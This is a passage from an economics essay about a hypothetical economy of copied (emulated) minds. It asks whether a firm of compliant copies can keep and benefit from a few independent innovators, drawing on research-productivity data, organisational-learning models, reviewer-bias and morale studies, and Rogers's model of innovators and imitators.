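where *m*(*n*) is the average of the highest of *n* independent draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 draws, it is about 2.5, so the best of 100 attempts by unrelated equals averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.8, √(1 − ρ) is about 0.45, and 100 copies of one template gain only about 1.1 over that template's own average. The template would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations better than the unrelated people to match them.

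| ρ | Average gain from 100 copies | Unrelated equals who would do as well | How much better the template must be to match 100 unrelated equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 16 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | about 7 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | about 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | about 2 | 1.9 |

The gain from running more copies grows very slowly. With ρ at 0.8, a million copies of one template gain about 2.2, still less than 100 unrelated minds of equal ability would.

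No one has measured ρ for copied minds, and 0.8 is just an illustration. The closest measurements are for language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested groups of 5 to 40 copies of one model in a forecasting market. The correlation was about 0.70 between copies and 0.40 between different models. At 0.70, 40 copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Groups of 40 copies were no more accurate than groups of five.

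An inventing firm should do better than that market at the same correlation. The market pools everyone's forecasts, so a shared error stays in the result, while the firm can keep only the best of 100 designs. That is why, in the table, 100 copies with a ρ of 0.7 are worth about seven unrelated people. But the firm gets this benefit only if it can recognise the best design.

It could also try to make the copies less alike. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), AI agents with varied personas produced less similar output than agents with the same persona and succeeded more often, but their output still became more repetitive as their number grew. *DIANOIA* (2026) gave agents the roles of minimalist, sceptic and explorer and tested them on 500 programming problems. The correlations between their successes were slightly negative, at about −0.15,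 so an agent was slightly more likely to succeed on problems where another failed.

The pump firm could train some copies of its engineer in chemistry and others in electronics for several years before giving them all the same problem. This would probably lower ρ, though we can't say by how much. The copies would know different things but would all start with the tastes and habits she had when the firm scanned her, including any reluctance to question the seals.

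### Do more researchers produce more progress?

Even if every copy had different ideas, a million of them wouldn't produce a million times the progress. Hanson made this argument on Overcoming Bias against people who thought emulated researchers would invent other kinds of human-level AI within hours. In their scenario, a million copies of top researchers replace a thousand average researchers. Each copy is 100 times as good as the average researcher and runs a million times as fast as a human. By their reasoning, progress would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

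Hanson replied that an emulation running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford this. He also doubted that the copies would be 100 times as good as average. Some researchers publish far more than others, but he wouldn't expect young copies of them to publish nearly as much if an employer assigned them to different subjects. He added that research progress, where economists had measured it, grew roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers would make about twice as much progress.

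The square-root rule doesn't refute the claim by itself. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that speed three centuries of research would still take only about eight hours. Hanson's point about cost matters more. (In the same post he expected ordinary AI research to need centuries, which has aged badly, but his points about cost and returns don't depend on that forecast.)

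Newer evidence on patents fits the square-root rule well. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links patents to census records for American firms from 1977 to 2021. Early in the period, a firm that raised its research spending by 1 per cent got about 0.26 per cent more patents. By 2016 it got about 0.48 per cent more, close to the 0.5 that an exact square root would give. At the 2016 rate, doubling research spending brings about 39 per cent more patents. The estimates compare each firm with itself at other times, but they don't prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents.

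The same amount of research may also achieve less as time passes. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, compared with about 5 per cent for crop yields. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

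Bloom and colleagues found that it took 23 times as many researchers to keep the whole economy growing at a constant rate. If inventors could sustain growth entirely by finding new products as improvements to existing ones ran out, a constant number of researchers should have been enough.

If ideas for better pumps became harder to find as quickly as ideas for better chips have, the pump firm would have to double its research staff about every ten years to keep improving its pumps at the same pace. That would be hard with human engineers but easy with copies. The firm would therefore have a reason to run more copies, but it would need more templates only if its existing copies kept trying the same failed approaches.

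Fort and colleagues dispute that ideas have become harder to find. They found that patents per dollar of research had risen, and that breakthrough patents, whose text is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, had risen too. According to Asterisk, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. Asterisk attributes slow growth to markets in which less productive firms keep their customers. But patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent, so the overall rise should not much reassure a company that makes pumps.

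A third explanation is more encouraging for an employer who can copy people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) attributes part of the decline in research productivity to the researchers themselves. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and the paper estimates that researchers' average ability fell by about 49 per cent as the profession drew in less able people. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s. On a logarithmic scale, a halving of ability would explain about a third of that fall.

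An employer that expanded by copying its best researchers would avoid this dilution. However, Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings, using a model that assumes ability has a lognormal distribution.

### One template, ten or a hundred?

Suppose the pump firm can choose from a million engineers, knows exactly how able each one is, and can pay for 100 attempts at a new pump. It could run 100 copies of the best engineer, 10 copies of each of the best 10, or one copy of each of the best 100. Choosing fewer engineers to copy raises their average ability but makes the attempts more alike.

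The best choice depends partly on how much ability varies compared with luck. In engineering, Janosov and colleagues attribute about 52 per cent of the variance in the impact of single works to luck, which leaves 48 per cent for the person. The GitHub study put the personal share at about 25 per cent. The table uses both personal shares. It shows how far the best attempt scores, on average, above an average engineer's typical attempt, measured in standard deviations of luck.

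| Templates | ρ = 0.8, person explains 48% | ρ = 0.8, person explains 25% | ρ = 0.3, person explains 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with 100 copies | 5.8 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 10, with 10 copies each | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 100, with 1 copy each | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

If copies of the same person think very much alike, copying ten people works about as well as copying a hundred, and clearly better than copying one. If copies think less alike, with a correlation (ρ) of only 0.3, and ability varies widely between people, the firm loses nothing by copying just the best engineer.

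In practice, whoever chose which innovator to copy wouldn't know who the best one was. Trial copies would help, but any error in choosing makes the top candidate less exceptional than she looks, which strengthens the case for choosing several people to copy. The case is also stronger if part of the success attributed to the person comes from reputation or money. Ibrahim and Zaki cite evidence that researchers who narrowly won a grant went on to get more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly missed one.

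These figures are for a single field, and the firm's inventions may draw on several. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists among the barriers to progress the growing amount that researchers must learn before they can contribute. Copying would greatly reduce the training needed, because the firm could train one copy for ten years and then duplicate it. But it couldn't keep retraining the same copy for one field after another. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience and to be most productive at a subjective age of about 50.

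The firm would therefore need a separately trained version for each field. It would need a different person for each field only if inventive talent doesn't carry over from one field to another, and Hanson's doubts about moving star researchers to new subjects suggest that it carries over only in part. An economy with a hundred fields would need a thousand innovators if each field needed ten templates and nobody excelled in two fields. That is as many people as Hanson expects to supply the entire emulation economy, including compliant workers. A pump firm that drew on five fields would need about fifty innovators, or fewer if some were good at more than one field.

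## Can one organisation hold an independent few and a compliant many?

If the pump firm chose fifty innovators, they would work among a million people selected for following instructions. Their ideas would be worth little unless the million adopted them, and the fifty might stop having unusual ideas if they gradually came to think like everyone else. A simple model from organisation research shows how a firm can learn from members who disagree with it, and why that learning tends to stop.

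### Slow learners and fast learners

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) represents reality as 30 yes-or-no questions. At the pump firm, one of them might be whether a pump needs seals. The organisation has 50 members, and each member starts with the right answer, the wrong answer or no opinion on each question, all equally likely. The organisation also has a "code" of official beliefs, like the pump firm's design manual. The code starts with no answers. Nobody in the model can check an answer against reality.

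Two things happen in each period. Wherever members disagree with an opinion in the code, each of them switches to the code's answer with probability *p*₁. The code, in turn, changes to match the members who are right about more questions than it is. If *k* more of these better-informed members reject the code's answer than accept it, the answer changes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*

where *p*₂ measures how readily the code changes. With *p*₂ at 0.5, a lead of one gives a 50 per cent chance of change, and a lead of three gives 87.5 per cent. Eventually all the members agree with the code and learning stops, even if some of the answers are wrong.

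March called members with a *p*₁ of 0.9 fast learners and those with a *p*₁ of 0.1 slow learners. A fast learner who disagrees with the code has a one-in-ten chance of still disagreeing after one period, while a slow learner has about a one-in-three chance even after ten. If the slow learner is right, the code has much longer to pick up the correct answer. Organisations ended up with the most accurate beliefs when the code changed quickly and the members changed slowly.

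At any given average learning rate, a mixture of fast and slow learners also ended up knowing more than a group who all learned at that rate. This doesn't show that a split workforce would do better, because the comparison holds the average fixed and selecting for compliance raises it. As the proportion of fast learners grew, organisations settled on their final beliefs sooner and those beliefs were less accurate. The comparison also stops at an average rate of 0.8, where one member in eight is a slow learner, whereas fifty innovators among a million workers would be one in 20,000.

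A fast learner who has adopted the whole code is no more accurate than the code, so that person's beliefs have no effect on it. One engineer who knows more than is in the manual could therefore change it, even when outnumbered by people who comply. A lack of variety is the bigger difficulty. Even the fast learners in the model start with 50 different sets of beliefs, and the code can pick up some of their correct answers before they conform. If all 50 were copies of one template, the code could learn only that template's beliefs, which would be right on about ten questions out of 30. The varied organisations in the simulations got more than two-thirds right.

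Slow learners are at a disadvantage until everyone's beliefs converge, because they contribute most of the improvement while the fast learners get most of the benefit. Fast learners know more when there are slow learners around, but slow learners gain nothing from the fast ones. Although the disadvantage is temporary, March saw no obvious reason for anyone to volunteer for it. He thought an organisation might struggle to keep enough slow learners if people could choose how fast to learn. The pump firm wouldn't have this problem, because it chooses its workers' temperaments when it chooses their templates.

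Change would be a worse problem for it. When each correct answer had a 2 per cent chance of reversing in each period, an organisation with a fixed membership improved at first, then declined until its beliefs were no better than guesses. By then everyone agreed, so nobody noticed that the world had changed. Replacing about a tenth of the members each period with newcomers who held random beliefs prevented the collapse. Newcomers who already resembled the code would help much less, and a firm that fills every vacancy with another compliant copy would hire only newcomers of that kind.

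The firm could also start a fresh copy of an innovator from a state it saved before she read the manual. That would undo her socialisation, but each new copy would arrive with the same outside beliefs.

Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, let the members experiment by sometimes changing a belief at random. Unrestricted experimentation helped a great deal, but with too much of it members discarded correct beliefs. He expected less from organisations that permit experiments only where they have no settled view, because their members would all test the same open questions and leave the settled ones untested. An independent department that could study anything except seals would have this defect.

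### Separate departments

In the model, the code always learns from people whose knowledge is better than what it contains. A real firm has to identify those people and then learn from them. Many firms try to make this easier by putting their innovators in a separate unit.

In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They called a firm ambidextrous if it gave the new venture its own staff, procedures and culture but tied the venture closely to the firm's senior management.

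| Where the firm put the venture | Attempts | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Inside existing departments | 7 | A quarter |
| In a team drawn from several departments, outside the usual hierarchy | 9 | None |
| In an independent unit with no tie to senior management | 4 | None |
| In an independent unit tied to senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The pattern is striking, but the evidence is weak. O'Reilly and Tushman sought out companies that were pursuing small and large innovations at once, so their sample doesn't represent firms in general. They counted an attempt as successful if it did well commercially or if the firm put what it had learned to practical use, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. The success rate of a quarter in the first row must be approximate, since a quarter of seven isn't a whole number. A design that worked half the time would still fail in all four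 attempts about once in sixteen.

Tushman, Smith and colleagues later reported on 22 innovations in 13 business units and concluded more cautiously that the ambidextrous design was "relatively more effective" (*Organizational designs and innovation streams*, 2010).

Projects that changed structure are slightly better evidence, because each can be compared with its own past. Eight moved to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them improved substantially. Three moved away from it, and two of those got substantially worse. But managers probably reorganise a project when it is doing badly, and some of those projects would have recovered anyway.

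However, when an innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly, ordinary departments did as well as ambidextrous ones. A pump without seals would replace the old pump, so the pump firm may gain less from a separate department than the table suggests.

The closest case to a split workforce is Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker. In 1991 its president, Glenn Bradley, cancelled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses and spent the whole corporate research budget on six attempts at a breakthrough. He put the new projects in autonomous units and chose leaders willing to challenge the status quo. The established business kept making small improvements and paid for the new projects. All the project leaders reported to one vice president, who knew the old business well and settled disputes over money and staff. Ciba Vision's sales rose from about $300 million to over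 $1 billion in ten years.

*USA Today* first kept its online news service apart from the newspaper. In 1995 the publisher, Tom Curley, let Lorraine Cichowski build the service on a separate floor with people from outside the paper. Other executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it, so it ran short of cash and lost talented staff. In 2000 Curley replaced her with a manager who favoured sharing news between print, online and television. The online unit stayed separate, but its head met the newspaper's editor every day. Curley also tied executives' bonuses to the results of all three businesses and dismissed several who wouldn't cooperate.

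A compliant workforce might have spared Curley some of this trouble. Executives selected for following instructions would presumably have shared their reporters and money as soon as he told them to. But he took about four years to see that isolation was the problem, and compliant executives would have been less likely to tell him.

Separation has worked better when somebody was already waiting for the product. In 1943, Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small, secretive design group at the aircraft company, built a prototype jet fighter in 143 days. The American military had asked for the plane, and Lockheed's factories then produced it in large numbers. In the 1970s, Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, PARC, developed a personal computer that Xerox never turned into a successful business. But Xerox made a lot of money from PARC's laser printer, which was much more like the copiers it already sold.

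*Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?* (Crouzet, He and colleagues, 2025) found that young American firms outgrow old ones when new technology requires a different style of work. Car companies, for example, are used to preventing errors, while software engineers need flexibility. The number of new patents in an industry made no significant difference to the growth gap. DuPont was more than a century old when it succeeded with nylon, partly because making nylon resembled making rayon, which it already made.

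To explain this, Crouzet and colleagues model a firm whose established business has built up rules. Managers in the new business lose a share γ × Δ of their working time, where Δ is the chance that the two businesses disagree about how to solve a problem and γ is the time it takes to argue past the existing rules. γ rises as a firm ages and adds rules. If the two businesses disagree about 40 per cent of problems, a manager loses 20 per cent of the working day when γ is 0.5 but only 4 per cent when it is 0.1.

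A firm that splits its workforce makes Δ large on purpose, because it puts people who question rules next to people selected for keeping them. (The study measured working style by occupation, so it offers only indirect evidence about temperament.) The firm can still keep γ small if the chief engineer can suspend a rule, because compliant managers will accept the suspension without a committee. The innovators then depend heavily on the chief engineer's judgement of which rules to suspend.

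### Would reviewers reject the new pump?

Experts tend to give lower scores to very new ideas even when they have nothing to gain from doing so. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school for their paper *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short research proposals to each of 142 leading researchers, who scored them out of ten without knowing who had written them.

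Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers also gave lower scores to work close to their own field, with the closest reviewers scoring about 1.1 points below the most distant. The effect of novelty was of similar size, and neither effect depended on the other, so a very novel proposal loses points for both reasons when a close expert reviews it. The same could happen to a new seal design at the pump firm, where the closest expert on seals is the chief engineer.

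Suppose a conventional proposal has an even chance of approval from a reviewer in a distant field, and that scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.7, as they did in the competition. If the reviewer instead works in a field close to the proposal's and takes off 1.1 points for that reason, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A very novel proposal that loses another 1.1 points for its novelty has a 10 per cent chance with the same reviewer.

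Asking more reviewers makes a novel proposal less likely to pass. If 15 reviewers each take off 1.1 points for novelty and the firm uses their average score, the proposal's chance of passing falls from 26 per cent to less than 1 per cent, because averaging removes the luck that might have let it through.

The low scores may be accurate, since Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel projects are worse on average. But a firm that wants breakthroughs should accept a lower average in return for a better chance of an enormous success, and nothing in the reviewers' scores suggested that they expected novel proposals to have a wider range of results.

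In 2017 Paola Criscuolo and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a professional services company, where moderately novel research projects received the largest share of the funding requested. Panels whose members had more varied expertise treated novel projects more favourably, but a panel of copies of one chief engineer would have no such variety.

These reviewers were not selected for docility, so a firm can't avoid the bias just by employing independent-minded experts. Compliant reviewers might be worse if they are less open to new ideas, as Hanson's reading of the personality research suggests, but they would be easier to correct. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers and giving them a calculated measure of each proposal's novelty. A compliant reviewer told to approve the best tenth of highly novel proposals will do so without objecting that they are odd.

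They also suggest giving researchers money with fewer conditions, which is what the independent department would have. The inventor could then build her pump without first asking a reviewer to imagine it. The firm would still have to decide whether to make a million of them, but it could first run the prototype for a year and measure the leaks. Compliant workers should be good at testing a pump against a specification. This reply is strong for pumps but weaker for inventions that are expensive to prototype.

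### Would the majority resent the innovators?

A well-designed product will still disappoint if the people who make it stop trying. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2016), in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, gave 378 workers in the Indian state of Odisha a month of full-time work in small factories. The workers sat in groups of three and made the same product as the rest of their group, such as rope or brooms, but each person worked alone for a flat daily wage. In some groups all three earned the same. In others the more productive workers earned more, with less than 5 per cent between one wage and the next.

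The economists compared people who earned the same wage but had different co-workers. Those who earned less than both of their co-workers produced 22 per cent less than people in equal groups, and their attendance was 12 percentage points lower. The better-paid members of unequal groups didn't work harder, and they also came to work less often. On the last day, each group built a tower and was paid according to its height. The unequal groups' towers were 17 per cent shorter, so resentment cost both the workers and their employer money.

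In the earlier example, giving independence to one worker in a hundred added 1 per cent to the firm's labour bill. If the arrangement also made the other 99 work 1 per cent less hard, its cost would about double.

Unequal pay did no measurable damage when workers could see the reason for it, either because the better-paid workers were clearly more productive or because the task made everyone's output easy to compare. Higher pay for innovators is hard to justify this way. A fitter can count the casings her neighbour has assembled, but she can't tell whether an engineer who has produced nothing for three years is close to a breakthrough or wasting everyone's time. Most innovators will have nothing to show in most years, even if the firm has chosen them well.

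Distance is a better defence. Managers kept wages secret, yet 87 per cent of the workers knew what both of their co-workers earned. They knew the wages in other groups only 7 per cent of the time. If people mainly compare themselves with those who sit beside them, innovators in another building will cause little resentment. But the inventors need to hear from the people who install and repair pumps, and the more the two groups meet, the more the majority will notice who gets to choose their own work. (The experiment varied only pay, so we don't know whether people resent unequal freedom as much.)

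The firm could try to select workers who don't mind unequal treatment, which is one of the easier things to test with trial copies. It could put copies of each candidate beside a better-treated colleague, measure what they produce, and choose a template whose output doesn't fall. The trials would have to be long, because the effects in Odisha seemed to grow in the later weeks. They would also have to be realistic, because a million copies of the chosen worker would share any resentment the trial missed.

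Selecting for compliance alone would not be enough. The workers in Odisha broke no rule by making less rope, since their employer paid them by the day. Someone can follow every instruction and still be unhappy, and Hanson reported that docile people tend to be more anxious than average. An emulation may also be unable to stay at home, so its resentment would appear only in its work. The firm would notice if a fitter assembled fewer casings, but it would be much less likely to notice if the fitter stopped suggesting better ways to assemble them.

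### Can the innovators work without colleagues?

Separating the innovators might also waste part of their talent, because good scientists make the people around them more productive. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

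Each star in the data had an average of 47 co-authors. If the co-authors were all roughly equally productive, a 5 to 8 per cent fall in each one's output adds up to the work of two to four people. An employer who counted only a star's own papers would miss this contribution.

The co-authors seem to have suffered because they lost a source of ideas. Those who worked on topics close to the star's suffered more than others, but those whose star had good connections at the main funding agency did not suffer more. Azoulay and colleagues found that closeness in subject mattered more than physical closeness, which helps the case for a separate department. The innovators could be in another building and still help the firm's other engineers, provided that the two groups work on related problems and talk to each other. But the co-authors were medical school researchers who could change their projects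 when a star gave them a better idea, while a compliant engineer would first need permission.

A star also has to be willing to help. In 2012 Alexander Oettl used the acknowledgements in scientific papers to measure how helpful scientists had been to others, then compared the quality of their co-authors' work before and after they died. It fell after the death of a helpful scientist, but not after that of a productive scientist who hadn't been helpful. If the pump firm picks its innovators partly for being headstrong enough to overcome resistance, it may lose some of the benefit they would bring to everyone else.

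Stars depend on their colleagues too. Boris Groysberg and co-authors found that star analysts on Wall Street did worse for at least five years after they changed employers, but those who took their teammates with them had no significant decline. Analysts rely on a firm's contacts and reputation more than inventors do, and the patent studies suggest that inventors keep much of their productivity when they move. Still, an employer that can copy people is unusually well placed to solve this problem, because it can scan and copy the star's whole team together.

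The organisation would then have to decide who belongs in the team. Cao, Pan and Evans (2025), in *Subjective Perspectives within Learned Representations Predict High-Impact Innovation*, used the text of past work to place millions of scientists, inventors, entrepreneurs, screenwriters and Wikipedia editors on maps of ideas. The most successful teams had members with similar backgrounds who approached the project from different directions. Teams whose members had very different backgrounds tended to do worse. People who brought a new perspective were more likely to generate the ideas and draft the paper, while those who brought only a different background more often did marginal tasks such as editing.

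On this evidence, the pump firm should staff its independent department with people who all know pumps well but disagree about what to do with them. Some compliant engineers could join too, since they share that background and can do the calculations and build the prototypes, but they would be less useful as a source of different perspectives.

A star who stays too long can hold back new ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent scientist died, outsiders began to publish more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Emulated stars need never die or retire, so an innovator who questioned the seals in her first year could still be running the department decades later and turning away engineers who question her pump.

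## Would competition between employers preserve the split?

Suppose the pump firm manages its two groups well and its innovators produce a pump without seals. A rival can buy one, take it apart and build its own version without paying any independent innovators. If copying is cheaper than inventing, every employer has a reason to leave inventing to others.

### Innovators and imitators

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) modeled the evolution of learning in a population of imaginary animals, some of which find things out for themselves while others copy. The model also fits firms if each generation stands for one round of products.

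There are two possible states of the world and two practices, each right in one state and wrong in the other. A firm gains *b* from the right practice and loses *b* from the wrong one. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which either state is equally likely. Innovators study the world at a cost *c* and always find the right practice. Imitators pay nothing and adopt the practice of a random firm from the previous generation, which may itself have been an imitator. A proportion *p* of firms imitate.

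Let *b* be 10, *c* be 4 and *u* be 0.2. An innovator always earns 10 − 4 = 6. What an imitator earns depends on the age of its information. If it copies an innovator, the information is one generation old and there is an 80 per cent chance that no disturbance has happened since. After a disturbance the practice is as likely to be wrong as right, so it is worth nothing on average. The copied practice is therefore worth 8. If the imitator copies a firm that had itself copied an innovator, the information is two generations old and worth 6.4. Averaging over all the possible ages, an imitator earns

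*b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

which is 8(1 − *p*)/(1 − 0.8*p*) with these numbers.

The first firm to imitate earns 8 while the others earn 6, so more firms follow. As more firms imitate, imitators increasingly copy one another and their information gets older. When *p* reaches 0.625, imitators also earn 6 and no firm gains by switching. That leaves 37.5 per cent of firms innovating.

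Every firm now earns 6, the same as if copying were impossible. Later researchers call this Rogers's paradox. Average earnings would peak at about 6.43 if 63 per cent of firms innovated. But that mix wouldn't last, because imitators would earn about 7.2 while innovators would still earn only 6.

So competition doesn't eliminate innovators in this model, but it leaves too few of them. *The forces at hand* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of evolving learners. Individuals who relied more on copying did slightly better than their neighbours, but a population that only copied scored 16.8, compared with 19.8 for one that never copied. Populations with intermediate amounts of copying scored between 19.7 and 19.8, so scores fell sharply only when nobody discovered anything for themselves.

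The stable share of innovators is sensitive to the numbers:

| Change to the example | Stable share of innovators | What each firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 6 |
| Innovating costs 3 instead of 4 | 58% | 7 |
| Disturbances are half as common | 17% | 6 |
| Copying wastes 10% of the benefit | 50% | 6 |
| Each imitator pays 0.73 to the innovators | 63% | 6.43 |

When copying is free, it pays only if innovating costs more than *u* × *b*, which is 2 here. Emulation might bring the cost below 2, since the pump firm could run an outstanding inventor for little more than the price of her hardware. In that case nobody would copy. But the cost would rise again if ideas became harder to find, and faster engineers could also copy a rival's pump sooner, before its design became outdated.

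### What the model leaves out

Rogers listed several simplifications in his model that might explain why learning from others seems so useful in real life. One is that imitators choose whom to copy at random, whereas a pump maker would copy the best pump on the market. If imitators could always find an innovator to copy, each would earn 8 however many imitators there were. A handful of innovators could then supply the whole industry, and the average would be close to 8. But each innovator would still earn only 6, and so would have a reason to stop innovating.

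The model also simplifies by assuming that nobody improves on what they copy. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* added age groups to the model and found that the paradox remained. It cites earlier theory that copying raises a population's average only if it makes finding things out easier or more accurate. Taking apart a rival's pump could do that, because it gives the engineer designing the next one a working example to start from.

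The same paper describes an escape proposed by Enquist and colleagues, in which "critical" learners copy first and find things out for themselves only if the copied practice proves unsatisfactory. Suppose every firm in the example does this and can spot a bad practice at no cost. A disturbance changes the state only half the time, so nine firms in ten copy the right practice and earn 10. The tenth pays 4 to innovate and is left with 6, which makes the average 9.6. Even if each firm had to spend 3 on testing what it copied, the average would still beat that of the best fixed mixture.

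Emulation suits this strategy because a firm could store its innovators for almost nothing and run them only when copying failed. But somebody has to notice the failure, and compliant workers may be slow to report that a design their superiors chose is no good. There may also be no failure to notice, because the old pump works well. Practices in the model are either right or wrong, so it can't represent a pump that satisfies everyone until a better one appears. A firm that innovated only when dissatisfied would probably never have questioned the seals.

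The model's most serious omission for a market is the loss innovators suffer when others copy them. Rogers assumed that the value of a practice doesn't depend on how many use it, and warned that the model would be a poor guide where it does. A pump firm loses sales to imitators. If each innovator lost 1 this way, and imitators gained nothing from that loss, the stable share of innovators would fall from 37.5 to 25 per cent and every firm would earn 5, less than if nobody could copy. But the model also leaves out what an innovator gains from having the market to itself until copies appear.

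### How much of the value do innovators keep?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 innovators kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. Keeping so little weakens the incentive to innovate, but it doesn't by itself let a rival undercut the innovator. We also need to know how much firms gain from one another's research.

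Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated two effects of one firm's research on others. Firms that use similar technology can learn from the research, while those that sell similar products can lose customers because of it. They measured how similar each pair of firms was in the kinds of patents they held and the industries where they sold. They used changes in tax incentives for research to identify cause and effect, and found that the gains from learning were much larger than competitors' losses.

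In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 American firms. They estimated that adding $100 to a firm's stock of research raises output across the economy by about $58 a year, but the firm's own output by only about $14. The earlier study's estimates were $55 and $21.

In the formula behind the $14, about $3.50 comes from the firm becoming more productive and about $10 from business taken from rivals. The $10 figure assumes that half of what rivals lose in market value reflects lower output and half reflects lower prices. If this is roughly right, competition provides most of the motive for research, even though it also discourages research by letting others learn from it. The pump firm worries about its rival's new pump because it could lose business to it.

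The gap between $58 and $14 may be overstated. *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (Arqué-Castells and Spulber, 2022) notes that some knowledge reaches other firms through deals such as licences, and that counting those deals narrows the gap. But *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) used a different method for the whole economy and still found benefits many times the cost. Employers who consider only their own profits would therefore pay for too few innovators, as they do in Rogers's model.

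### The decline of the corporate laboratory

The large corporate laboratory is the closest thing to an independent department in recent history. In the 1960s, DuPont's scientists published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than those of MIT and Caltech combined, according to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023). DuPont published 749 scientific articles in 1994 and 245 in 2015, while its annual patents more than doubled over roughly the same period.

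Other companies did much the same. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, matched scientific papers and patents to more than 4,000 listed American firms. Between 1980 and 2006, the average number of papers from firms that published at all fell by about 60 per cent, while the average number of patents doubled. Some of the fall is due to new firms that never did much science. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their papers by about a quarter per decade, mainly in the best journals.

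A rise in the cost of research could have had the same effect, but on its own it should also have made a firm's existing scientific knowledge more valuable, because that knowledge would have cost more to replace. Instead, investors came to value it less, both in share prices and in acquisitions, while valuing patents as highly as before. This suggests that doing science had become less profitable for the firm that paid for it.

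Imitation may be part of the reason. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) traced which patents cited 800,000 corporate papers. Firms published more research when their own patents used it and less when their rivals' patents did. Between 1985 and 2015, rivals' use of corporate science grew roughly tenfold, while firms' use of their own science grew about fivefold. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer do not claim in the working version of the paper that these associations are causal.

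They are also hard to reconcile with Lucking and colleagues' finding that private returns to all research and development were about as high in 2015 as in 1985. Both could be true if firms protected their returns by moving money from science, which they publish, to product development, which they can patent. That would be a discouraging precedent for the split workforce, because companies kept the part of invention that is easiest to direct and cut the part in which researchers had the most freedom.

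Another explanation is that universities began to license their discoveries, and start-ups turned them into products that large firms could buy. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi cite a survey in which 49 per cent of innovating firms had got their most important new product from outside. If that is the main reason, the independent innovators moved to other employers, and the split is now between organisations rather than within them.

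An emulation economy could end up the same way, with small firms of independent innovators selling designs to large firms of compliant workers. The pump firm would then not have to house both groups. But start-ups are worse at large projects that need many kinds of expertise. The transistor depended on Bell Labs metallurgists who had learned to purify semiconductors while making radar parts during the war. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (2025) that patents now use less novel science than they used to, and that the drop correlates with large firms' withdrawal from research.

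The decline has not been universal, and it may have partly reversed. Businesses paid for 35 per cent of American basic research in 2023, up from 21 per cent in 2012, according to NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*. Anderson (2023) notes in *Business Sector Increases Funding for Basic Research* that before 2016, their share had last reached 30 per cent in the 1950s. The share may have risen partly because federal funding had barely grown since 2005. But in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, Shvadron (2024) found large increases in corporate papers on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and robotics. Large firms evidently still pay for science they expect to use themselves.

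Companies that imitate others also need some researchers. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) describes laboratories that American companies ran between 1945 and 1980 largely to understand and use science done elsewhere. A pump firm that relies on copying would need engineers who can tell which rival design is worth copying and why it works, but those engineers might not have to be independent.

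### Patents and secrecy

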